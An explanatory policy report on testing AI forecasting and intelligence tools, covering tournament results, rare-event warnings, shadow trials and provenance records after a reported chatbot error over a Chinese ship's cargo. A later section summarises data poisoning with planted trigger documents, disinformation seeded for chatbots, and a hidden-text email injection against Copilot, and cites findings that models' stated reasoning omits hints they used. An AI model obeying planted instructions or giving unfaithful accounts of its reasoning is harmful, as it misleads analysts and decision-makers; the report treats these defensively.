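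The human forecasts in the comparison are old and few. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable over time. It has planned a new human round for autumn 2026. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that these forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the point is fair, since teams usually do better.

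Dominus raises a problem that matters more to a government, which is that a system can score well on market questions by relying on the market's price. Entrants can see that price from ten days before the forecast is due. Even so, 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correcting for the number of comparisons. The benchmark's own simple models, which work without fresh news, scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, and answering 50% every time scores 50. A full system with search tools would probably see its score fall less without the price. The office should still test its system on questions that have no price to consult, because no market trades on what happens to X's president if Washington withholds $300 million.

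Metaculus runs a fairer contest between people and machines called FutureEval. For Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 of the same questions as the bots in early 2026. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. The professionals had three days and could discuss each question among themselves. Metaculus combined their forecasts into one, did the same for the ten best bots, and compared the probabilities that each team had given to what actually happened:

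score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 a year earlier. They had gone from giving the actual outcome roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did to giving it 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the next season, which is also too small to distinguish from zero. The professionals no longer lead "by a large margin", as Good Judgment's reply had said, citing Metaculus.

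The near-tie was between teams, but an office might buy only one system. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, so adding more systems doesn't keep helping. An office would do better to combine a few systems that have each done well.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building it. The win is weaker evidence than FutureEval's results. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in Astral Codex Ten, notes that a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Of the ten highest-placed people in the spring cup, only two were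 in the top ten partway through the summer one. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results" than the results of stringent contests.

### What the tournaments leave out

The summer cup covered about four months, and FutureEval's spring questions had all resolved by the end of May, but many national security decisions concern events years away. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over such periods, though AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. Agreement between forecasters can't substitute for known outcomes, because they could all be making the same mistake. For example, when Alexander asked how likely Americans were to have half as many colds by 2040,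 two AI systems answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5–10%.

Conditional questions, such as those about the payment to X, are another gap. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year before the 2026 results and found that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers believed that newer systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and were preparing a better test.

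The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to study whether AI can tell what a choice causes. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see how much difference the decision made. Success in the game would show that a system can reason about causes, but nobody can replay a season of X's politics, so a deputy would still have to take the system's estimate for X largely on trust.

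The tournaments also provide little evidence of how well a system predicts rare events. About a third of FutureEval's spring yes-or-no questions resolved as "yes". A system can do well on such questions and still be of little help in predicting wars if only one country in a hundred enters a war in a given month.

### Conflict models and the start of wars

Specialists have built models for that second kind of question. ACLED pays about 150 researchers around the world to record riots, crackdowns, gang fights and military attacks. Its model, CAST, combines those records with indicators such as infant mortality and peace talks and predicts organized political violence up to six months ahead. For July 2023, it correctly predicted that the Brazilian state of Ceará would have two battles, four attacks on civilians and no bombings. UN agencies and the Dutch foreign ministry use CAST. The UN Development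 Programme and the EU's diplomatic service have adopted another of these models, ViEWS. Håvard Hegre, who leads ViEWS, has trained NATO officials to use it.

ACLED's chief data scientist told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict. That helps explain why Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme distrusts forecasts of new conflicts. In a country at war, last month's violence is a good guide to next month's, but a model of a peaceful country has no recent fighting to work from. Scognamillo argues that the available data often miss what triggers a crisis. Growing inequality, for example, may matter less than a change in how people see it.

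Even a success as impressive as the Ceará forecast is weak evidence of CAST's average accuracy, and criminal factions there were already fighting. A fair test would compare CAST with a crude rule that repeats last month's figures. The same caution applies to a forecast by the International Organization for Migration, a UN body. On 1 April 2026 it predicted that drought, floods and fighting would drive 304,362 people in Somalia from their homes within three months. On 20 April one of the organization's data scientists thought the figure might prove only a few per cent off, but more than two months of the period remained. The six-digit figure also implies more precision than the model had yet demonstrated.

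### Brenner's case that surprise will remain

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, doubts in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that any of this will prevent intelligence surprises. He argues that the data are a problem because countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, secrecy rules keep information apart, and adversaries plant falsehoods, which AI makes easier to produce. A system trained on the past will also tend to dismiss what has never happened before. He gives the example of the CIA analysts who concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba, reasoning that Moscow had never done such a thing. American spy planes had also stopped flying over the island for 38 days.

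Brenner's other objections would apply even to a system with perfect data. Leaders ignore warnings of events they have already ruled out, as Israel's military intelligence chief did before Egypt attacked across the Suez Canal in 1973. Governments also react to one another, so a prediction can change the behaviour it describes, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. A more humanlike AI would have its own biases. Brenner concludes that machines are generating probabilities about a future "that is not amenable to probabilistic quantification".

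The 2026 results contradict that last claim, at least for clearly defined events a few months away. People and machines have given useful probabilities for hundreds of these events, including one-off political ones. Only scored forecasts can show how well language models predict events, so the results also answer a common objection, which Trey Herr makes for the Atlantic Council, that the models are built to predict the next word. That objection describes only how developers train them.

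The rest of Brenner's case is stronger. Tournament forecasters answer questions that somebody has already thought of, and public information usually bears on the answers. A secret decision to attack may leave no public trace, in which case a calibrated system would give the attack a low probability and miss it, as everyone else would. His Cuban example, though, is an argument against relying on precedent, whether people or machines do it. It concerns human analysts, and a good human forecaster who started from the base rate would probably have made the same mistake.

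AI systems might help a little with failures of imagination. Brenner recalls that senior American officers refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because the idea seemed too improbable. A system that drafts fifty questions in a few minutes might well include one about such an attack. An official would still have to keep that question on the list, and a low probability would not be a reason to stop watching for an attack.

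### Why warnings of rare events are mostly false

Suppose a system watches many peaceful countries and flags the months in which it expects a war to begin. In this invented example, wars begin in 10 of 1,000 country-months. The system catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 5% of the quiet months, which would sound impressive to a prospective buyer.

| | War begins | No war begins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
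| System gives a warning | 8 | about 50 | about 58 |
| System gives no warning | 2 | about 940 | about 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about one warning in seven comes before a war, because there are so many quiet months that false alarms in 5% of them far outnumber the wars. For even half its warnings to be correct, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8% while still catching eight wars.

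The system is still informative, because a warning raises the chance of war from 1% to about 14% and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. Whether 14% justifies a response depends on the response's downsides, and the deputies should settle this when they agree their triggers. Either way, they should be given the 14% figure, because they may assume that war is likely if they see only a red light.

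Common measures of accuracy do not show all this. The system classifies about 95% of months correctly, while one that never gives a warning would be right 99% of the time. The Brier score, where lower is better, shows only a small benefit from the warnings. Forecasting 1% every month would score 0.0099, while forecasting 14% in the flagged months and 0.2% in the others would score 0.0089. For rare events, the office should report hits, misses and false alarms separately.

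Ten wars are also too few to establish the system's hit rate. If it predicted eight of them, a standard 95% interval for its true hit rate would run from about 44% to 97%. An office that watched 20 countries would need more than four years to collect those 1,000 country-months. In the meantime, it could test how well the system predicts earlier steps, such as troop movements or a border closure, but good results on those would not prove that the system could predict war.

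### Leakage in tests on past events

Testing a system on past wars is a shortcut that risks leakage, in which information from after the supposed forecast date gets into the answer.

After the war with Iran began, Alex de Waal, a scholar of conflict at Tufts University, informally tested Claude, Anthropic's language model. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking it to write the memo that a national security adviser might have given the president, using only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier, two days before the attack. In four minutes, Claude produced a memo warning that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz, mobilize allied militias and strike American and Gulf facilities. Claude put the chance of a rapid Iranian collapse at 10–15%, of a prolonged regional war at 40–50%, and of a stalemate that strengthened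 hardliners at 35–45%.

De Waal sensibly checked that every source the memo cited was dated 26 February or earlier, but later knowledge could still have reached the memo in other ways. If Claude's training data covered any of the war, telling it to ignore that information would not remove it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, cites a study in which models told to pretend ignorance still had a 52% gap in their Brier scores. A search engine can also return an old page that someone has since edited, or give later coverage an old date.

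The prompt itself contained a clue to the outcome, because people who know what happened tend to ask about the details that mattered. De Waal asked about joining Israel in an attack that began by killing Iran's supreme leader, but a planner in February would have had many other possibilities to consider.

This doesn't prove that the memo relied on hindsight. The Joint Chiefs had warned Trump about the strait before the war, and a model could have produced the same warning from older material. But the memo still can't be scored as a forecast, because its scenarios have no deadlines and a prolonged war could also strengthen hardliners.

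A careful test on past events uses a model whose training ended before those events, a fixed archive of documents from the time, and a complete list of questions that people wrote at the time. Such tests help developers compare versions of a system because they can rerun the same questions. Several claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters before 2026 relied on less careful tests, and according to Metaculus's synthesis, one of those claims did not hold on a different set of questions. The office can reject a system that forecasts past events poorly, but it should approve a system only on the basis of its forecasts of future events.

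### Running a shadow trial

In a shadow trial, the system forecasts real questions as they arise, and the office records and scores the forecasts without showing them to decision-makers. Withholding the forecasts prevents an untested system from influencing decisions. It also keeps the test valid, because if officials saw a 40% chance of a coup and prevented the coup, the forecast would be scored as an error.

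The trial compares the system's forecasts with those of the office's analysts and a crude rule. The analysts answer the same questions by the same deadline, before seeing the system's forecasts. A separate experiment is needed to test whether people improve or worsen those forecasts after seeing them. The crude rule is usually the base rate, calculated from comparable cases chosen before the trial starts. For questions about continuing violence, the rule could be that next month will resemble this one. If a system can't beat these rules, its forecasts should not be included in read-ahead papers.

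Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows what a public version of such a test might look like. The group, which monitors American democracy, lists forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, with the companies' reasoning. It warns that the forecasts were made on different dates. A government trial should avoid that, because later forecasters have more news to draw on. The office should seal every forecast with the time it was made. It should also enter a stated default when the system fails to answer, so that skipped hard questions don't make the system look better.

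The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas an AI forecast from the company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Analysts' time is the main expense of a test, so the office needs to know how many questions they must answer.

### How many questions are enough

The fairest way to compare the system with the analysts is question by question. If the system gives an 80% probability to an event that happens and the analysts give it 60%, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, a difference of 0.12 in the system's favour. The analysts may do better on the next question, so the trial tests whether the average difference is larger than luck would produce.

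Suppose the office wants to detect an average difference of 0.02, and the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15, meaning that they typically fall about that far from their average. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, and the standard error is 0.15 divided by the square root of the number of questions, n. For an observed difference of 0.02, the interval just reaches zero when:

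n = (1.96 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 216

The office therefore needs at least about 216 resolved questions, but that number gives it only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of exactly 0.02. In about half of all trials, the observed difference will be smaller than 0.02, and the interval will then include zero. For an 80% chance, the office needs about 440 questions. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many questions in either case.

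By the same arithmetic, FutureEval would need about 800 questions, rather than 99, to distinguish an average gap of 1.25 points from zero. This estimate is based on the interval that Metaculus published for the spring season.

These calculations assume the questions are independent, but forecasts on five questions about one coup in X will tend to be right or wrong together. If the differences within each group of five have a correlation of 0.5, the office needs three times as many questions, about 650 instead of 216. Spreading the trial over many countries and subjects is usually easier than writing hundreds more questions about X.

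At 20 independent questions a month, a trial would take 11 months to reach 216 questions and nearly two years to reach 440. Using questions that resolve quickly would shorten the trial, but it can leave the sample with mostly questions about exchange rates and press conferences. The sample should resemble the questions the deputies ask, even if that makes the trial slower.

### Scores by topic and horizon

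A forecasting system can have a good average score and still do badly on one subject. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI year after year, despite doing well on other subjects. In the invented results below, a lower Brier score is better.

| Questions | Number | System | Analysts | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and leaders, under 3 months | 90 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
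| Economy and debt, under 3 months | 80 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Political violence, under 3 months | 60 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| All topics, 3 to 12 months | 30 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Total | 260 | 0.135 | 0.145 | 0.177 |

With the same standard deviation of 0.15, the margin of error on the total is about 0.018. The system has clearly beaten the base rate, but its lead of 0.01 over the analysts could be luck. The analysts lead by 0.02 on political violence, but with only 60 questions the margin of error is almost 0.04. The office can't yet say whether the system or the analysts are better at forecasting violence, and it knows almost nothing about how either performs over the longer horizon.

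Because the system answers in minutes, matching the analysts could be enough. Before the trial, the office could decide to accept a system that is no more than 0.02 worse than the analysts. Here the interval runs from 0.028 better to 0.008 worse, so the system passes overall. The office might reasonably start showing the deputies the system's forecasts on elections and debt, and keep its forecasts of violence in the shadow trial for another year.

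An institution testing a forecasting system should choose the question categories before seeing any scores. If it divides 260 questions into twenty small groups afterward, it will probably find one in which the system looks highly accurate by chance.

### Retesting and withdrawal

A year-long trial will often outlast the model it began with. Newer models are better on average, but the office can't assume each replacement will be better. In FutureEval's spring comparison of models using the same prompt, GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 at a high reasoning setting and 4.6 at the standard one. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at its high setting, although the margins of error overlapped. An office that lets its supplier change the model or a setting without notice may therefore lose more accuracy than it gained by choosing the system.

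A model left unchanged becomes less accurate as its knowledge of the world goes out of date. Metaculus's synthesis cites a test in which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Giving the models recent documents reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. Approval should therefore expire after a fixed period, even if the system hasn't changed.

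The office should test the system again after any change to the model, the instructions, the search tools or the final adjustment of probabilities. That last adjustment is easy to overlook. Many developers fit a curve to a system's past forecasts to correct it for being consistently too cautious or too bold. Metaculus found that this improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, almost as much as the difference the office designed its trial to detect.

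The retest can be shorter than the original trial because the office runs the old and new versions on the same live questions. The two versions usually give similar answers, so the differences between them vary less. If the standard deviation of those differences is 0.05 instead of 0.15, about 24 questions are enough for a 95% interval to exclude a difference of 0.02. Testing on past questions can reveal the crudest faults in a day. In Metaculus's tournaments, bot developers have lost heavily because of an error in units, and some of their systems gave near-certain answers because they treated open questions as settled.

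Before anyone in government depends on the system, the office should write the rule for withdrawing it. The office might suspend forecasts on a topic if the system does no better than the base rate over the latest 100 questions, and suspend all forecasts if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone. A rule for confident mistakes is also useful. If a system is well calibrated, about two of 40 independent forecasts of 5% should come true. If six or more do, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a well-calibrated system would do that badly in only about one in 70 such sets.

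These checks should take place quarterly and use fixed limits. Someone who recalculates the scores every day will eventually find a bad run even in a good system, and without fixed limits, a supporter of the system could always ask for another month before it is suspended. A suspended system returns to the shadow trial, where it continues to produce forecasts that decision-makers do not see. Analysts' forecasts replace its forecasts in the read-ahead papers.

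## Checking where a prediction came from

Before acting on an answer, an official needs to know whether it rests on good evidence, which a shadow trial can't show because it only measures how often a system is right on questions of a given kind. In the spring of 2026 the American military came close to boarding a Chinese ship because, until the last moment, apparently nobody who received an intelligence report had checked where its central claim came from.

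### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published on 18 September 2026, first reported that the military had circulated a claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim spread in a report during the war with Iran and caused immediate alarm.

The account rests on four anonymous sources. News outlets in several countries have repeated it without adding sources, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story in the Straits Times, reports that Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, had no immediate response.

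The claim about the cargo was a machine inference rather than a forecast. Whatever the ship was carrying was already on board, so officials could have checked it that day. Boarding the ship would have settled the matter, but it was the most dangerous option, and officials could have made an easier check at every earlier step.

The episode began when an analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The check at this step is whether anyone has tested the system on this kind of work. Many items used in nuclear programmes, such as pumps and valves, also have ordinary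 industrial uses, and a chatbot that summarizes reports well may be poor at telling them apart. A specialist in nuclear equipment might have caught the error at this step by reading the manifest.

Accounts of the next step differ. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot itself combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government files. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst gave it both. If the analyst chose the material, a colleague could have asked for a list. If the chatbot found it, the analyst may never have known which documents it used, and only an automatic log would show them. Either way, the analyst could have asked the chatbot the same question twice, once using only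 the secret material and once using only the public material. If the nuclear claim had appeared in only one answer, the analyst would have known which set of documents to read.

The chatbot then wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot misread a technical term, confused two shipments or invented the connection. A second analyst who read the same documents without seeing the chatbot's answer would have had a fair chance of catching any of these mistakes.

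The rarity of such cargo was another reason for doubt. As with warnings of war, most alarms about something so rare are false, even when the system is accurate. If, for example, one ship in 2,000 carries nuclear components and a system catches every one but wrongly flags 1% of the others, a flagged ship has only about a 5% chance of carrying them. The analyst presumably had some reason to ask about this ship, which would raise that figure, but it would have to be much higher to justify an armed boarding.

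The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. When a chatbot reformats a text, it can also change the claims, for example from "may be consistent with" to "is carrying". Reformatting also removes the question and answer that would have shown readers they were looking at a chatbot's opinion. A reviewer can check the formatted report by comparing every factual sentence with the document that supports it.

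The report then circulated. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nothing is known about what checks the report went through beforehand. A second person with the power to hold the report back could have asked which document identified the cargo, and refused to release it without an answer.

Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board, which Schuler attributes to two of CNN's four sources. Officials examined the evidence behind the report only shortly before the planned boarding, when they discovered the chatbot's role and its mistake and called off the operation. It is unclear from the accounts what prompted them to check. A command could require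 its own intelligence staff to examine the evidence behind a report before any aircraft takes off.

One of CNN's sources said that the report was "entirely false" and that the episode "almost started a war". The second claim is one person's opinion, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. The Maritime Executive considers the mistake merely a misuse of resources, since officials caught it in time. But it is risky to rely on a safeguard that catches mistakes only after aircraft have taken off, especially since CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

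### What a provenance record contains

A provenance record is a note attached to a prediction that lists the system, data, prompts and human checks behind it. Two American directives already require part of this. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate information from their own judgments, and consider alternatives. Directive 206 requires them to cite the sources behind an analytic product and describe the quality of those sources.

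| Entry in the record | What it would have shown about the ship | What the directives already require |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim, with its probability | A machine inference about cargo already on board | Likelihood, confidence, and a line between information and judgment, but no mark for a machine's judgment |
| System, version and test results | Whether the chatbot was approved for identifying cargo | A general description of methods |
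| Exact question and full answer | Whether the analyst had suggested a nuclear link | No specific rule |
| Documents used, their dates, and the passage behind each claim | Which document, if any, identified the cargo | Citations and descriptions of sources |
| Human checks, and what remains unchecked | Whether anyone had read the manifest itself | No itemized list |
| Later uses of AI | That AI also wrote the formatted report | No specific rule |
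| Other reports using the same model or documents | Whether a second report was real confirmation | Partly covered by the description of sources |

The directives would have helped if the analyst had followed them, because no sound source identified the cargo as nuclear. It is unclear whether they applied, since they govern analytic products from the intelligence agencies and this report came from a military command. Even under the directives, a chatbot's false claim could have looked properly sourced if the analyst had cited the intelligence on the manifest, which was real and about the right ship. Linking each claim to a specific passage would let a reader check the passage and see that it doesn't support the claim.

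The record should come from the software's logs, not from the chatbot's explanation of its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint it had used. The rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models' explanations may be more complete, but an analyst can't verify that from the explanations alone.

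Few officials will read a full log, so a short version should be attached to the report. For the ship, it might have read: "A chatbot identified the cargo from intelligence on the manifest and intercepts. No person has confirmed this. AI also drafted the text." The agency that produced the report would keep the rest of the log for anyone cleared to read it. Keeping the rest separate also protects secrets, because an analyst's questions can reveal more about what an agency is looking for than the finished report does.

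A simple "AI-assisted" label would be much less useful, because readers need to know whether AI supplied a fact or only tidied the prose. They will also ignore the label if most reports soon carry it. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI service, within five months. Analysts may leave off a label that makes colleagues distrust their work, which is another reason for the software to attach it automatically.

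### What the CIA and the Pentagon have said

The CIA has publicly acknowledged the problem. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said analysts were already experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite AI-assisted insights. He reportedly raised four questions: how to source and validate such analysis, how much confidence to attach to it, how to tell a machine's synthesis from a person's judgment, and what standards should govern AI-generated content in finished intelligence. These are the right questions, and the ship report would have failed on all of them. But Ellis was describing experiments rather than a rule that analysts must follow.

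The Pentagon has mostly emphasised speed. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026 and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Hindustan Times quotes the accompanying memo's aim of giving three million civilian and military personnel access to leading American models "at all classification levels". The Pentagon has also kept its principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable and people to exercise judgment over their use. However, the traceability principle doesn't specify what an analyst should write on a report, and officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence community use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce.

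Three Democratic senators want inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to investigate the ship incident and a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly used outdated geographical data. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Their letter relies on press reports for both incidents, so it doesn't independently confirm either.

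The senators also criticized the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which Joe Biden issued in October 2024. A framework published with that memorandum barred agencies from circulating analysis based solely on AI output without a clear warning to readers. Such a warning might have stopped the boarding earlier, although an agency could have argued that the ship report wasn't based solely on AI.

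A realistic aim for procedures is to let officials trace a claim and find mistakes in it before they act. The senators want standards to ensure that no intelligence product contains AI-generated errors, but no procedure can achieve that, just as none can eliminate human errors.

### Checking and speed

One objection is that checking cancels the speed that made AI attractive. The Cipher Brief says that an analyst may now receive correlations from a machine in seconds but still wait hours or days for interagency coordination, source validation and approval to publish. It also reports that AI helped American forces strike roughly 13,000 targets in the 38-day air campaign against Iran. Officers working at that pace will not welcome additional checks.

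Software can automatically log the model, the prompt and the documents, so most of the record takes no extra time. Having a person read the original documents is slower, and much of the delay that The Cipher Brief describes is probably spent waiting for that person to be available. Having a reviewer on call would shorten the wait without weakening the check.

In some cases, an hour's delay also matters less than it seems. A cargo ship doing 14 knots covers 28 nautical miles in two hours, and aircraft can easily find it again. Commanders could have checked the manifest while the boarding party got ready and lost almost no time. Checking was possible even at the air campaign's pace. It averaged about 340 targets a day, so spending an hour on each would have taken about 43 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a real demand on staff, but a modest one for an operation of that size.

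The amount of checking should depend on how officials plan to use the answer. A chatbot's summary of Chinese newspapers needs little checking, because officials can correct a mistake the next week. A claim that might lead officials to send armed troops onto another nuclear power's ship needs a full check. If there is no time for one, the commander can waive it, but should do so explicitly and on the record.

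Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce quickly, and that younger analysts used to such tools might trust them too readily. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one of the sources said, in Ynetnews's account. Accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny a person's would get is called automation bias. Because of it, a signature from a hurried reviewer who has already seen the machine's answer gives little assurance that the claim is sound. For the most serious claims, the reviewer should read the documents and write down a conclusion before seeing the chatbot's.

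### Agencies that share a model

Officials often check a prediction by asking whether other agencies agree. Agreement is strong evidence if the agencies reached their conclusions separately, but much weaker if they all consulted the same model.

Suppose the evidence leaves an even chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components. Five agencies assess it, and each is right 70% of the time whether or not the components are there. If the assessments are independent, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. After five of them:

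odds = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

probability = 69 ÷ 70 ≈ 99%

Now suppose that all five agencies gave the same documents to the same model and passed on its answer. Once the model answered "yes", all five were certain to report "yes", so officials have only one assessment. It is right 70% of the time, so the probability that the answer is correct is 70%. Anyone who mistakes the five copies for independent assessments will think the chance of being wrong is about 1 in 70, when it is 3 in 10.

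Real cases will fall somewhere between these extremes. Let s be the chance that the five assessments all repeat one answer, and suppose they are otherwise independent. The probability of five "yes" answers is then:

if the components are there: 0.7s + 0.7⁵(1 − s)

if they are not: 0.3s + 0.3⁵(1 − s)

| Chance of a shared answer (s) | Probability of nuclear components after five "yes" answers |
|---|---|
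| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 87% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 70% |

Even a 10% chance that five assessments agree because of a shared cause removes most of the reassurance their agreement gives. Five independent assessments would all be wrong in the same direction only about once in 400 cases, so when all five are wrong in this way, their errors nearly always share a cause.

Even before AI, separate reports could seem to confirm one another when they all relied on the same source. Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had mobile biological weapons laboratories, largely on the word of one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims reached officials through many separate reports. When agencies share an AI model, the same problem can occur on every subject at once, and they may not notice because they are reading different documents.

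American agencies already share some tools. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across all 18 intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built system that summarizes public and commercially available information. Osiris draws on several commercial models, which helps guard against one model's mistakes, but the CIA would not name them. The variety of tools that officials complained about to CNN makes common rules harder to enforce, and it may not protect agencies from sharing mistakes. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so two agencies could use systems with different names and still receive the same model's mistake.

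The simplest remedy is to have agencies use different models, but each one needs its own contract, security approval and testing, and different models still make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, in one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built the models. A second model is worth having, but officials should not treat its agreement with the first as fully independent confirmation.

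Agencies can also divide the data between teams. One team might work only from satellite images of the ship and another only from intercepts, so that a false document misleads just one of them. But some conclusions emerge only when the data are combined, so the teams should share their data once each has written down its answer.

The third remedy is for one group of analysts to work without AI. Their predictions can be useful even if they are less accurate than the model's. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, the model is right 70% of the time and the analysts are right 60% of the time. If both independently predict the event, its probability rises to 78%. If the model predicts it and the analysts don't, the probability is 61%, and the chair can tell the leaders about the disagreement. The main drawback is time, since people may need days for work that takes a model minutes.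 Agencies would also have to keep some analysts in practice and make sure that none of them used a chatbot. That is too much work for routine reports but reasonable before a military operation.

### Inputs that an adversary has corrupted

None of CNN's sources suggested that anyone had planted false information about the Chinese ship. But an adversary could try to, because a system that collects public material will also collect whatever an adversary publishes.

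One way to tamper with a prediction is to corrupt the text on which developers train the model. In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number stayed about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more text. Making a model produce gibberish is much easier than making it give convincing false predictions about one country's ships, and the tested models were small by current standards. Still, the result is evidence that a few false documents can affect a model even when its training set is enormous.

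It is easier to fill the web with false stories for a chatbot to find when it searches. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on falsehoods spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, and found that they repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. A later study by Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found Russian disinformation in only 5% of chatbots' answers, mostly on subjects that reliable sources had written little about. Their explanation, that chatbots repeat disinformation when reliable sources are scarce, is plausible and worrying for intelligence work. There may be only a few web pages about an obscure cargo ship, for example, and an adversary could have written all of them.

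A document can also contain instructions meant for the AI system. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security revealed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an outsider make the assistant leak internal data by sending an email with hidden text. The recipient did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. A chatbot that reads open web pages alongside secret intercepts, as the one in the ship case may have done, faces a similar danger. An adversary could plant instructions in a web page to try to change the chatbot's conclusion as well as extract secrets.

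Adversaries are already collecting this kind of material. Schuler reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described an Iran-linked actor who had used Claude to gather public information on American naval forces, including ship and aircraft transponder identifiers. Anthropic did not describe any falsification, but someone who knows how to build such a data set also knows which public records an American system is likely to read.

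Analysts can test for this by removing each source in turn and asking the question again. If the nuclear claim disappears when one web page is removed, they know to investigate that page. They should also look for at least one supporting source that the adversary could not have written. Before approving a system, the testing office can plant false documents in a separate copy of it and measure how often they change its answers. Analysts can also use the dates in the provenance record to catch a more ordinary problem, outdated data like that cited by the senators in the Minab case.

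### Models that tell users what they want to hear

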